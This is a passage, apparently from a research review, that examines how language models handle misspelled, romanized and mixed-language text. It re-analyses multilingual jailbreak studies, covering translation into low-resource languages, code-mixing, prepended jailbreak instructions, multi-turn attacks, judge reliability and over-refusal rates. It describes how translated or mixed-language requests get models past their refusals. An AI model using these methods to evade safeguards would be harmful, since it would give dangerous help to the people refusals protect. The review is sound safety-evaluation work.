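The team chose questions that most of the models answered correctly in their original form, so almost any change is likely to lower the score. Rewording alone lowered the English score by 8%, which is a fairer baseline than zero for the 15% loss from typos. Code-switching lowered scores no more than rewording did in Farsi and only slightly more in Turkish and Chinese, so these models could still understand simple questions that mixed languages.

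Romanization and styled letters did far more damage. Writing the Chinese questions in pinyin, the standard romanization, without tone marks cut average accuracy from about 92% to 37%, not far above guessing. Pinyin without tones is ambiguous even for human readers and rare in training data, so the result may not apply to languages that people routinely write in Latin letters online. Styled letters, by contrast, lose no information, because each one corresponds to exactly one ordinary letter. The model with the tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, lost only 9%, because that tokenizer converts styled letters to ordinary ones before splitting the text. The other 13 models lost between 58% and 67%.

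*Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov, 2026) studied look-alike letters in real scanned reports in Uzbek, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, sometimes in the same sentence. The scanning software often picked the wrong alphabet for letters that look identical. When used to correct the text, Qwen2.5-7B restored 52.4% of these letters but introduced 1,132 new errors. This tested repair rather than comprehension, but it suggests that the model could often work out the intended letter from the context.

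Averaged over all the types of change, losses ranged from 17% with the tokenizer TokenMonster to 27% with Tekken, from the French company Mistral. The differences were larger for some combinations of language and damage. With keyboard errors in Turkish, the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer lost 13% and the one with the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, lost 34%. TokenMonster tends to represent a word the same way whatever its capitalization or spacing, and Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this is why it did well. But the TokenMonster model also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76% compared with an average of 84%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

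### Token counts for the same sentences

Altıntaş and colleagues also measured how many tokens each tokenizer needs for the same sentences in different languages. They used FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated sentences. In the table, the English text always takes 100 tokens, and the last column repeats the average loss from damage.

| Tokenizer | Italian | Turkish | Chinese | Farsi | Average loss from damage |
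|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 230 | 334 | 499 | 945 | 17% |
| XGLM | 124 | 112 | 115 | 121 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 147 | 143 | 127 | 155 | 24% |
| GPT-2 | 202 | 245 | 321 | 535 | 25% |
| Qwen-3 | 164 | 163 | 102 | 263 | 26% |

A sentence that takes 20 tokens in English would take about 31 in Farsi with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 107 with GPT-2's. Such gaps raise costs and use up more of the model's limited input length, but they do not predict how well a model handles damaged text. TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer, needs more than nine times as many tokens for Farsi as for English, yet the model using it lost the least performance. None of the study's measures of token efficiency correlated significantly with performance on the benchmark.

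### Real misspellings and scanned documents

Random typos can differ from the mistakes people make. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected one-letter corrections from the edit history of Wikipedia in English, German, Spanish, French, Hindi and Turkish. They then replaced roughly one word in ten in test sentences with its uncorrected form. They trained each of nine models, which had between 0.2 and 13 billion parameters, for three tasks. Average scores fell by between 2.3 points for the largest model, mT5-13B, and 4.3 points for BLOOM-7B.

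The averages combine different tasks. Scores fell by less than one point for sorting requests by intent, such as playing music or booking a restaurant. They fell by about five for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, partly because those examples were longer and contained about three times as many errors. For the third task, finding names in text, the researchers simulated keyboard errors because the Wikipedia list contained few names. Some of the "misspellings" were also valid words, such as the German *hörten* ("heard") for *hören* ("hear"), so they changed the grammar rather than the spelling.

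Scanned documents have more errors, and these can fall on the words a question asks about. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) asked six models questions about old newspapers and books, using both the raw output of the scanning software and a corrected version. Qwen2.5-72B's responses contained the expected answer 60.0% of the time with the corrected English text and 54.3% with the raw text. In French, the share fell from 57.6% to 46.1%, although the French scans had only about half as many character errors.

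Much of this loss may be in wording rather than meaning. A model that finds the right passage but copies a misspelled name from it gets no credit, because the expected answer has the correct spelling. On a looser measure of answer similarity, Qwen2.5-72B lost only 4.5% in English and 1.8% in French. The German results were far worse, falling from 16.4% to 6.5%, but native speakers rated the correctness of the German reference answers at only 1.59 out of 5, so these results are weak evidence about comprehension.

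### Damage that a reader can undo

A model's ability to recover the meaning of damaged text depends largely on whether the rest of the text supplies what is missing. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered 10% of the words in four English benchmarks, changing one character in each. When they swapped neighboring characters, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Adding filler such as "um" or "you know" made almost no difference on either.

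Most of the failures in mathematics involved damaged numbers. A reader can guess that "expkains" means "explains", but can't tell from the rest of a word problem that a 52 should have been a 25. Some of these wrong answers may therefore be correct for the problem with the damaged numbers.

A control experiment by Zhu and colleagues only partly supports their claim that fragmentation causes most of the damage. They added neutral words to clean problems until they were as long as the misspelled ones. Llama-3.1-8B did only slightly better on the padded problems, solving 66.2% of them compared with 64.2% of those with keyboard errors. It solved 68.2% of the problems with swapped letters, which were just as fragmented. The size of the effect also varied between experiments, with keyboard errors at the same rate lowering the model's accuracy by 18 points in the main experiment and 5 in the control.

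How hard damaged text is for a person to read does not reliably predict how hard it is for a model. Korean groups its letters into syllable blocks, so one wrong key can produce a different valid syllable or break the block apart. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) introduced such errors into up to 25% of the syllables in exam questions but left the answer options unchanged. The score of EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a Korean–English model, fell by up to 10.0 points. Removing a quarter of the spaces, which people find disruptive, had almost no effect on any of the four models tested.

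Models may be able to cope with kinds of damage they have not seen before. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small, simplified language models only on clean sequences and found that they could still often give the right output when part of the input was missing or wrong. If this holds for large models, they might understand corrupted text even if it is rare in their training data. The first of the three claims behind the safety concern, that such text is common in training data, would then matter less.

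### Larger and newer models

Most of these experiments used models of one to thirteen billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. Larger models handle some kinds of damage better, but not others. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of three sizes with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. The loss from typos and similar noise in English fell from 20% at 300 million parameters to 15% at one billion and 9% at seven billion, while the loss from styled letters stayed between 57% and 60%.

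Released models, which were trained on much more text, did even better on the same questions. Noise lowered Qwen3-30B's score by 3% in English and Gemma-2-9B's by 1%. In the other four languages, however, they lost 14% and 12%, and styled letters still lowered their scores by more than a third. Each language had only 40 basic questions, so differences of a few percent mean little, but the gap between English and the other languages appeared in most of the released models.

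Even strong models lose more accuracy when the questions are harder. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, with 100 questions from each of their four benchmarks. Keyboard errors in 10% of the words lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5%. With reasoning set to high, its accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Extra reasoning therefore did not repair the damage, though the sample is too small to be sure that it made things worse. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), the older GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9% on a broad knowledge test with typos in 5% of the words. It still scored 68.8% with typos in 75% of the words, so a capable model can understand much of even heavily misspelled English.

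A model's accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to its accuracy on damaged text. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests without training them for the task. Among the 28 that did reasonably well on clean text, typos lowered scores by between 1.3 and 26 points. Qwen2-7B had the highest score on clean text, but typos lowered its score by almost nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B, although the researchers tried only one random set of typos.

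These differences between tasks matter for safety because refusing a harmful request requires a model to recognize what kind of request it is, much like sorting by intent, while giving useful help often requires getting names, quantities and steps right, which is closer to the mathematics problems. Moderate typos should therefore cause errors in the details of an answer before they prevent the model from recognizing the kind of request, at least in models that are good at sorting damaged requests. If such a model answers a misspelled request that it would refuse in clean English, the reason is probably not that it failed to understand the request.

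The styled letters are the closest comparison to mojibake in these experiments, since both replace ordinary characters according to a fixed rule. The large losses on styled letters show that models do not always undo a reversible substitution. But mojibake usually turns one character into several, and some kinds may be far more common in training data than circled letters, so models could understand it better or worse. The experiments also poorly represent the languages that mojibake damages most. Five of the six languages in the Wikipedia study use the Latin alphabet, and the *TokSuite* questions cover only languages with plenty of text online.

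## Safety tests with translated prompts, 2023 to 2026

Translation is the simplest way to test whether refusals carry over to unfamiliar text. Researchers translate harmful requests that a model refuses in English, then count the harmful answers. The translated text contains no damaged characters that could affect the result. In 2023, two studies found that OpenAI's models answered many more of these requests in low-resource languages than in English. Most tests of newer models have found much lower rates, but they use different prompts, languages and graders, so only some of the figures are comparable.

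### GPT-4 in twelve languages

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an English benchmark, into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent each translation to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated the response back into English and sorted it by hand into one of the three classes used by Wei and colleagues. They counted a response as harmful if it encouraged the request or offered at least one step toward fulfilling it.

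| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (original) | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |

In the other four languages (Hebrew, Arabic, Chinese and Ukrainian), between 2% and 7% of the responses were harmful.

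GPT-4 gave a lower rate of harmful responses in Hmong than in Zulu because it understood Hmong poorly, not because it refused more requests. It refused less than 5% of the Hmong requests, and it often just named the language of a Hmong or Guarani request or translated it into English. Excluding unclear responses, 86% of the Hmong responses were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu and 49% in Scots Gaelic. Even GPT-4's harmful answers in low-resource languages were less detailed than those it gave to a well-known English jailbreak.

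### How pooling raises the rate

This study's best-known figure, 79%, is the pooled success rate for the four low-resource languages. Yong and colleagues counted a request as successful if at least one of its four translations drew a harmful answer. No single language had a rate above 53%. If the four outcomes were independent, about 16% of requests (0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840) would draw no harmful answer, and the pooled rate would be 84%. The actual rate is close to this because GPT-4 tended to answer different requests in different languages.

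A pooled rate applies only to someone who can try all four translations. The rate would be 53% for a Zulu speaker and 16% for a Guarani speaker.

The 79% is a combined rate for four low-resource languages, but summaries of the study, including the review by Lemofouet and colleagues, often compare it with the individual rates for larger languages, each below 15%. The table gives combined and individual rates for each group of four languages.

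| Group | Average of the four languages | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Guarani) | 35% | 79% |
| Mid-resource (Bengali, Thai, Hebrew, Ukrainian) | 8% | 22% |
| High-resource (Hindi, Arabic, Chinese, Italian) | 3% | 11% |

The gap is large on either measure, so the main finding holds.

Even without translation, repeated attempts raise a pooled rate, which counts a request as a success if any attempt works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A 1% chance per attempt therefore becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They also sent 50 unaltered English requests to Llama 2-7B, an open model from 2023. When the model answered each request once, their judge model, Qwen3, labelled none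 of the answers harmful. With 100 answers per request, the pooled rate was 50%.

### MultiJail

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues first tested 15 harmful prompts in 30 languages. ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5) gave unsafe answers to about 11% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource ones (those making up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl). For the main test, they built MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. They translated the responses into English with Google Translate and used GPT-4 to grade them.

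| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.9% | 10.2% |

Both models were about three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. But ChatGPT's low-resource average depends heavily on Bengali, where its unsafe rate was 28.3%. Its rate in Swahili was 7.9%, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language.

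GPT-4's low-resource rate of 10% is much lower than the 35% average that Yong and colleagues found, although both teams tested the same version of the model. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of languages. The two studies' rates nearly match in Bengali (12.7% and 13.3%) and in Arabic (3.5% and 3.7%). But Yong and colleagues classed Bengali as mid-resource, and the languages in their low-resource group had far less text online. Results for "low-resource languages" therefore depend on which languages a study puts in that group.

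Deng and colleagues also placed a widely shared English jailbreak instruction before each prompt. ChatGPT's unsafe rate in English rose to 72.1%, and its average in the other nine languages was 80.9%, with little difference between high- and low-resource languages. When the researchers translated the instruction as well, the average fell to 58.7%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suggest that the model's incomplete understanding of the translated instruction unintentionally made it safer.

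### Four African languages in 2026

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025 in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They machine-translated the prompts, translated them back and kept only those whose back-translations were unusually close to the original English. This left 47 single prompts from MultiJail and 55 conversations from a collection of multi-turn English jailbreaks.

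Rates of harmful answers to the single prompts were low. Only DeepSeek-V3 went above 10%, with 17.4% in Zulu (about eight answers) and 13.0% in Swahili (about six). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). A sample this small can easily miss a real difference. A model that gave no harmful answers to 47 prompts could still have a true rate of about 6%.

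Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation alone no longer gets past refusals, and they contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili in 2023. That figure comes from a test by Deng and colleagues that put the English jailbreak instruction before the request. Without the instruction, the 2023 rates for Swahili were 7.9% for ChatGPT and 6.4% for GPT-4, so the rate for plain Swahili requests from MultiJail may have changed little since then.

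The conversations had far higher rates. For this test, the researchers sent each model the original messages one after another, whatever it replied.

| Language | Lowest rate of the seven models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 83.6% |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% | 78.2% |
| Swahili | 41.8% | 70.9% |
| Xhosa | 21.8% | 58.2% |
| Zulu | 21.8% | 58.2% |

English was among the most vulnerable languages, partly because the collection contains only conversations that had already succeeded in English. The results still show that low success rates for single requests are a poor guide to success rates in longer conversations, in any language.

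Harmful response rates rose with translation quality (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the quality measure). Marx and Dunaiski infer that poor translation, rather than stronger safety training, kept the rates low in Xhosa and Zulu, where the models also gave more irrelevant and garbled replies. But correlations this high were probably calculated from averages for a handful of languages. The languages with the worst translations also have the least training text, so the models may have understood those languages less well.

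To test their explanation, the researchers asked native speakers to correct the first message and then continue the conversation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. The speakers themselves judged whether the result was harmful.

| Language | Scripted messages | Native speakers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
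| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski interpret the gains in Xhosa and Zulu as confirmation that translation had been the obstacle. The English result weakens this interpretation, because English needed no translation and gained 15 points, more than either language. Most of the improvement could therefore come from people adapting to the model's replies, which a fixed script cannot do.

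The samples are also very small. The results for individual models cover 9 to 26 conversations per language, and only one person tested Swahili. The three Zulu speakers' success rates ranged from 29% to 79%, a larger difference than between any two languages in the table.

### Plain and adversarial requests

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared plain requests with adversarial ones in ten languages. The study used AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied benchmark, to test GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two Qwen2.5 models and two Llama 3.1 models. GPT-4o also judged the responses in their original language.

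With plain requests, the two commercial models' unsafe rates varied little by language. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's rate ranged from 3% in German to 8% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 1.5% in Bengali to 6% in English and Swahili. The open models' rates varied much more. Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 2% in English to 39.5% in Swahili.

Atil and colleagues then used two known jailbreak methods, one that rewrites the request as a logical formula and one that surrounds it with adversarial instructions. They report that the usual pattern reversed, with high-resource languages becoming more vulnerable than low-resource ones. Their HarmBench results, averaged across the six models, support this for only one of the methods.

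| Type of request | High-resource (4 languages) | Medium-resource (3) | Low-resource (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 16% | 28% |
| Logical formula | 52% | 51% | 37% |
| Adversarial instructions | 62% | 66% | 64% |

Logical formulas worked best in larger languages, probably because a model has to be proficient in a language to decode them. Adversarial instructions worked about equally well on average in all three groups, but some models were more vulnerable in English and others in other languages. Qwen2.5-14B's unsafe rate was 99.5% in English and 71% in Telugu, while GPT-4o's was 15% in English and 82% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili. The strongest models had apparently learned to resist this attack better in English than in other languages.

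Lemofouet and colleagues summarize this study as finding low-resource languages more vulnerable to both methods, which the results for logical formulas contradict.

### Newer models

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on change over time because it tested several generations of models with the same prompts and the same judge, GPT-4.1. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public English benchmark. They were machine-translated into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba, and translators corrected the results. The judge marked each response as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected response neither helped nor refused, often because the model had misunderstood the prompt. The table gives averages over the seven African languages.

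| Model | English, harmful | African languages, harmful | African languages, deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 19% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7% | 18% | 9% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers only slightly more often in the African languages than in English. Several other recent models had large gaps between the languages. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to 2% of the English prompts and 58% of the Yoruba ones, and the Yoruba rate was higher than GPT-4's rate in Zulu in 2023. Translation alone can therefore still get harmful answers from some commercial models.

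Newer GPT models gave fewer harmful answers and refused more often on a larger set, which adds prompts adapted to African settings and others written for them. Across six of the languages, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 38% of the prompts and refused 18%. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 24% and refused 61%, and GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 9% and refused 83%. The team had removed newly written prompts that GPT-5.2 easily refused, so these figures may understate its improvement.

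The judge, GPT-4.1, was unreliable in some languages. Native speakers labeled 1,500 responses from five of the models, and GPT-4.1 agreed with their majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic. Gaps of a few points could therefore result from grading errors.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on a version of HarmBench in 60 languages, the most of any of these studies. To keep the translating model from refusing, they replaced the harmful terms in each prompt with placeholders, translated the rest and then filled the gaps with similar terms, so the translations don't exactly match the English prompts. The table shows six of the models.

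| Model | Original English, harmful | Translations, harmful | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 25.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

A perfect safety score in English predicted little about safety in other languages. Olmo, GPT-OSS and Apertus-v1.5 all gave no harmful answers in English, but only Olmo had a high harmful response rate when prompts were translated. GPT-OSS and Apertus-v1.5 also refused many harmless prompts, so part of their low rate reflects general caution. Their over-refusal may be somewhat overstated, because human raters agreed with the "harmless" label only 65% of the time in a sample of those prompts. Qwen3.5-27B had a low harmful response rate with little over-refusal,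 so a model can give few harmful answers without refusing many harmless prompts.

Tests of other leading models mostly cover languages with a large online presence. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models' safety scores on English prompts with their scores on those prompts plus prompts in three other languages. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, and its drop on the three other languages alone must be larger. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model's refusals varied little across seven languages. Hindi and Korean probably had the smallest online presence of the seven, so the result is not evidence about languages such as Zulu or Hmong.

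### Why single-turn rates fell

Part of the apparent fall in unsafe answers since 2023 comes from comparing different tests. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 35 of 375 translated HarmBench prompts (9.3%) and none of 75 in English. It attributes the fall from GPT-4's 79% to two more years of multilingual safety training, but the 79% was a pooled rate for a different model, tested in different languages and on different prompts. The average for single languages in 2023 was 35%, and GPT-4's rate in Bengali was 13%.

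Tests of the same model can give very different results. On HarmBench's standard requests in Bengali, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found an unsafe rate of 8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Atil and colleagues found 54%. The first test used fewer prompts, a different translation system and a judge with one billion parameters. The 46-point gap is larger than most of the reported changes over time.

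The choice of judge alone can change the measured success rate almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 AdvBench requests into the four low-resource languages from the 2023 study and sent them to three small open models. The pooled success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a stock refusal phrase, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a Qwen3 judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Many responses contained no help. In 31 of 50 responses selected from Vicuna-7B, the model had only translated the request back into English. Yong and colleagues counted such responses separately, so this does not undermine their figures.

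Judge models also tend to be less accurate in low-resource languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two judges with human labels on 50 prompts per language. The better judge matched the human labels on every Korean prompt but on only 70% of the Swahili prompts.

Akinode and colleagues found a large improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 with the same prompts and judge, so grading does not explain everything. Better comprehension may have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists capability scores of 94.0% to 99.2% in Swahili and 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba, so the best current models are nearly as capable in these languages as in German. But better comprehension can raise both refusals and harmful answers. On the newly written Amharic prompts, deflected responses fell from 50% with Grok 3 to 27% with Grok 4.3, while refusals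 rose from 37% to 54% and harmful answers from 13% to 18%.

Better comprehension would lower the harmful response rate only if refusals learned in English carry over to languages the model understands well, or if developers add safety data in those languages. The test results do not show which explanation is right, because developers seldom publish how much safety data they use in each language. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refuse English requests about equally often, but their harmful response rates in African languages are 32% and 4%. The difference could reflect the larger model's greater ability, its later training or both.

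Developers may also have trained their models on the test prompts. AdvBench and MultiJail have been public since 2023, and models now do much better on AdvBench than on HarmBench. In Bengali, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 0.8% of AdvBench requests and 8% of HarmBench requests. When Akinode and colleagues adapted the JailbreakBench prompts to African settings, Claude Opus 4.8's harmful response rate rose from 2% to 11% in English and from 4% to 8% in the African languages. The change in English shows that a prompt's wording and subject can matter more than its language. The adaptation also made some requests more specific and may have made others seem less harmful, so the change is not clear evidence that the model was trained on the original prompts.

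## Safety tests with mixed languages and romanized text

Many multilingual people mix languages in ordinary messages. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, an article about the safety of multilingual models, gives the example "Yaar, what's the scene", an English question that opens with the Hindi word for "friend". People often romanize languages such as Hindi and Urdu because most keyboards show Latin letters, and typing with them saves switching to another layout. Few people follow an official romanization in chat, so the same word can have several spellings. Mixing and romanization often go together, since it is easier to mix Hindi with English when both are in Latin letters.

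Mixing languages leaves part of a request in a language that safety training covered well, while romanization keeps the language but replaces every character with Latin letters. The main studies of refusal all use machine-generated prompts, so their results may not fully apply to the mixed or romanized text that people type.

### Prompts that mix up to ten languages

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, 2024) measured harm, refusal and comprehension separately. For each of the 315 MultiJail prompts, GPT-4o combined the English original and its nine translations into one prompt, which contained about eight languages on average. GPT-4o also graded the responses. A response that declined the request but gave unsafe details could count as both a refusal and harmful.

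| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, mixed | Refused, English | Refused, mixed | Understood, English | Understood, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 15% | 30% | 99% | 53% | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 26% | 99% | 54% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1% | 3% | 99% | 67% | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 3-8B | 16% | 34% | 97% | 45% | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen 1.5-7B | 20% | 47% | 94% | 52% | 90% | 85% |
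| Mistral-7B | 18% | 43% | 97% | 54% | 91% | 70% |

For these six models, the average harmful response rate more than doubled, from 14.2% to 30.4%. The paper's summary, however, reports "46.7% more attacks" than in English.

The English rates are surprisingly high for models that refused at least 94% of the same prompts. The study must have counted at least 12% of GPT-4o's English responses as both refusals and harmful. Deng and colleagues found that an older version of GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to only 0.6% of these English prompts, so the judge in the later study probably had a much lower threshold for harm. The rates are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within the study.

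The models also understood the mixed prompts less well. If GPT-4o understood every prompt to which it gave a harmful answer, it answered 39% of the mixed prompts it understood harmfully, compared with 15% in English.

Much of the increase may come from the languages in the mixture rather than from mixing itself. Prompts entirely in Javanese had an average harmful response rate of 26.0%, not far below the 30.4% for mixed prompts. Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful answers more often to prompts in Javanese (8.9%) and Korean (13.4%) than to mixed prompts (3.2%).

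Hardly anyone writes a message in eight languages, so a further test that mixed two to ten languages is more relevant to ordinary use. GPT-4o and Llama 3-8B gave harmful answers more often as the number of languages rose, and even two languages led to a higher rate than one. The rate also rose with more low-resource languages in the mixture. In each of three model families, larger models gave fewer harmful answers to the ten-language prompts, refused more of them and understood them better. Greater ability therefore did not widen the gap in this test, although the larger models may also have had better safety training.

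When GPT-4o's translations of the English prompts replaced MultiJail's human translations, Mistral-7B's harmful response rate fell from 43% to 35% and its comprehension rate rose from 70% to 82%. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the harm was easier to recognize in the machine translations because they were more direct, while the human translators used slang and indirect expressions. Tests that rely on machine translation may therefore underestimate how often models fail on natural wording.

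### English mixed with one other language

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested a more common kind of mixture, combining English with each of ten languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Arabic, German and Spanish. The other language supplied the grammar and about 60% of the words. A general set of questions covered subjects such as extremism and violence, and a smaller local set covered subjects that are sensitive in particular cultures, such as caste discrimination. GPT-4o judged whether each response was harmful or offensive.

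| Model | General, English | General, mixed | Local, English | Local, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4B | 9% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 49% | 75% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 18% | 72% | 74% | 85% |

The largest increase, from 9% to 68%, occurred only in phi-4B on the general questions. The Llama and Mistral models already gave harmful answers to about three-quarters of the local questions in English, so mixing languages could add little. Many of the questions invite prejudiced answers rather than dangerous instructions, so these rates are not comparable with those for AdvBench or HarmBench.

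A shortage of training text does not explain the increase. For phi-4B, the rate on general questions was highest when they were mixed with German (84%), a language with a great deal of text online. But the study compares mixed prompts only with English ones, not with prompts entirely in German or Hindi, so it cannot separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of using a language other than English.

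The two sets of general results may also cover different numbers of prompts. Every English rate corresponds to a whole number of responses out of 74, but most of the mixed rates do not. If the researchers left out some mixed prompts or responses, the comparison could be biased in either direction.

To explain the failures, Banerjee and colleagues used integrated gradients to estimate how much each word of a prompt contributed to the response. In one example with Mistral-7B, the word for "destruction" scored 0.92 in the English prompt but 0.33 in the Hindi–English version.

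Raw scores are hard to compare between prompts, so the researchers ranked the words in each prompt by score and calculated

change = 1 / (rank in English) − 1 / (rank in the mixed prompt)

A word's fall from first to fourth place counts as a change of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, while a fall from tenth to fortieth counts as only 0.1 − 0.025 = 0.075. The measure therefore mostly reflects changes among the most influential words. Words such as "disgusting" and "parasites" lost influence when a model responded safely in English and harmfully to the mixed version. The ranks changed little when both responses were harmful or both were safe.

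Banerjee and colleagues conclude that mixing languages makes models overlook the words that signal harm. But their scores measure how much each word in the question contributed to the response the model gave, and a refusal naturally depends more on the offensive words than an answer does. The change in scores could therefore be a result of the model answering rather than the reason it answered.

The researchers also translated only the most toxic words of an English question and asked Mistral-7B to reply in mixed language. For Bengali, the harmful response rate was 28% with one word translated and 18% with two, compared with 64% for fully mixed questions. For Spanish, it was 51% and 39%, compared with 76%. When they translated less toxic words instead, the average harmful response rate stayed at about 65%. The researchers infer that the surrounding words matter more than the toxic words,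 and propose selectively translating risky words as a defense.

This experiment started with English questions rather than repairing mixed ones, so it did not test a defense. Mistral-7B's rate for the original English questions was 20% in the Bengali set and 19% in the Spanish set. Translating two toxic words therefore barely changed the Bengali rate but doubled the Spanish one.

### Mixing and romanization in 18 languages

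Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, compared several ways of changing the same requests. They took 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and had GPT-5.4 write a harmless counterpart for each, with the same structure and about the same length. They divided 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available. They then tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a multilingual model from Cohere, with four versions of each prompt:

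- **Translation:** Google Translate put the whole prompt into the other language.
- **Repeated translation:** The prompt went into the other language, back into English and into the other language again.
- **Mixing:** Only the words that distinguished the harmful prompt from its harmless counterpart changed language, and the rest stayed in English.
- **Romanization:** A program converted the translated prompt into Latin letters. Romance languages such as French, which already use them, received some Cyrillic letters instead.

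A separate model, WildGuard, classified English translations of the responses. Any response it did not label a refusal counted as a successful attack, so the study's "attack success rate" is a non-refusal rate. The table gives some of the rates.

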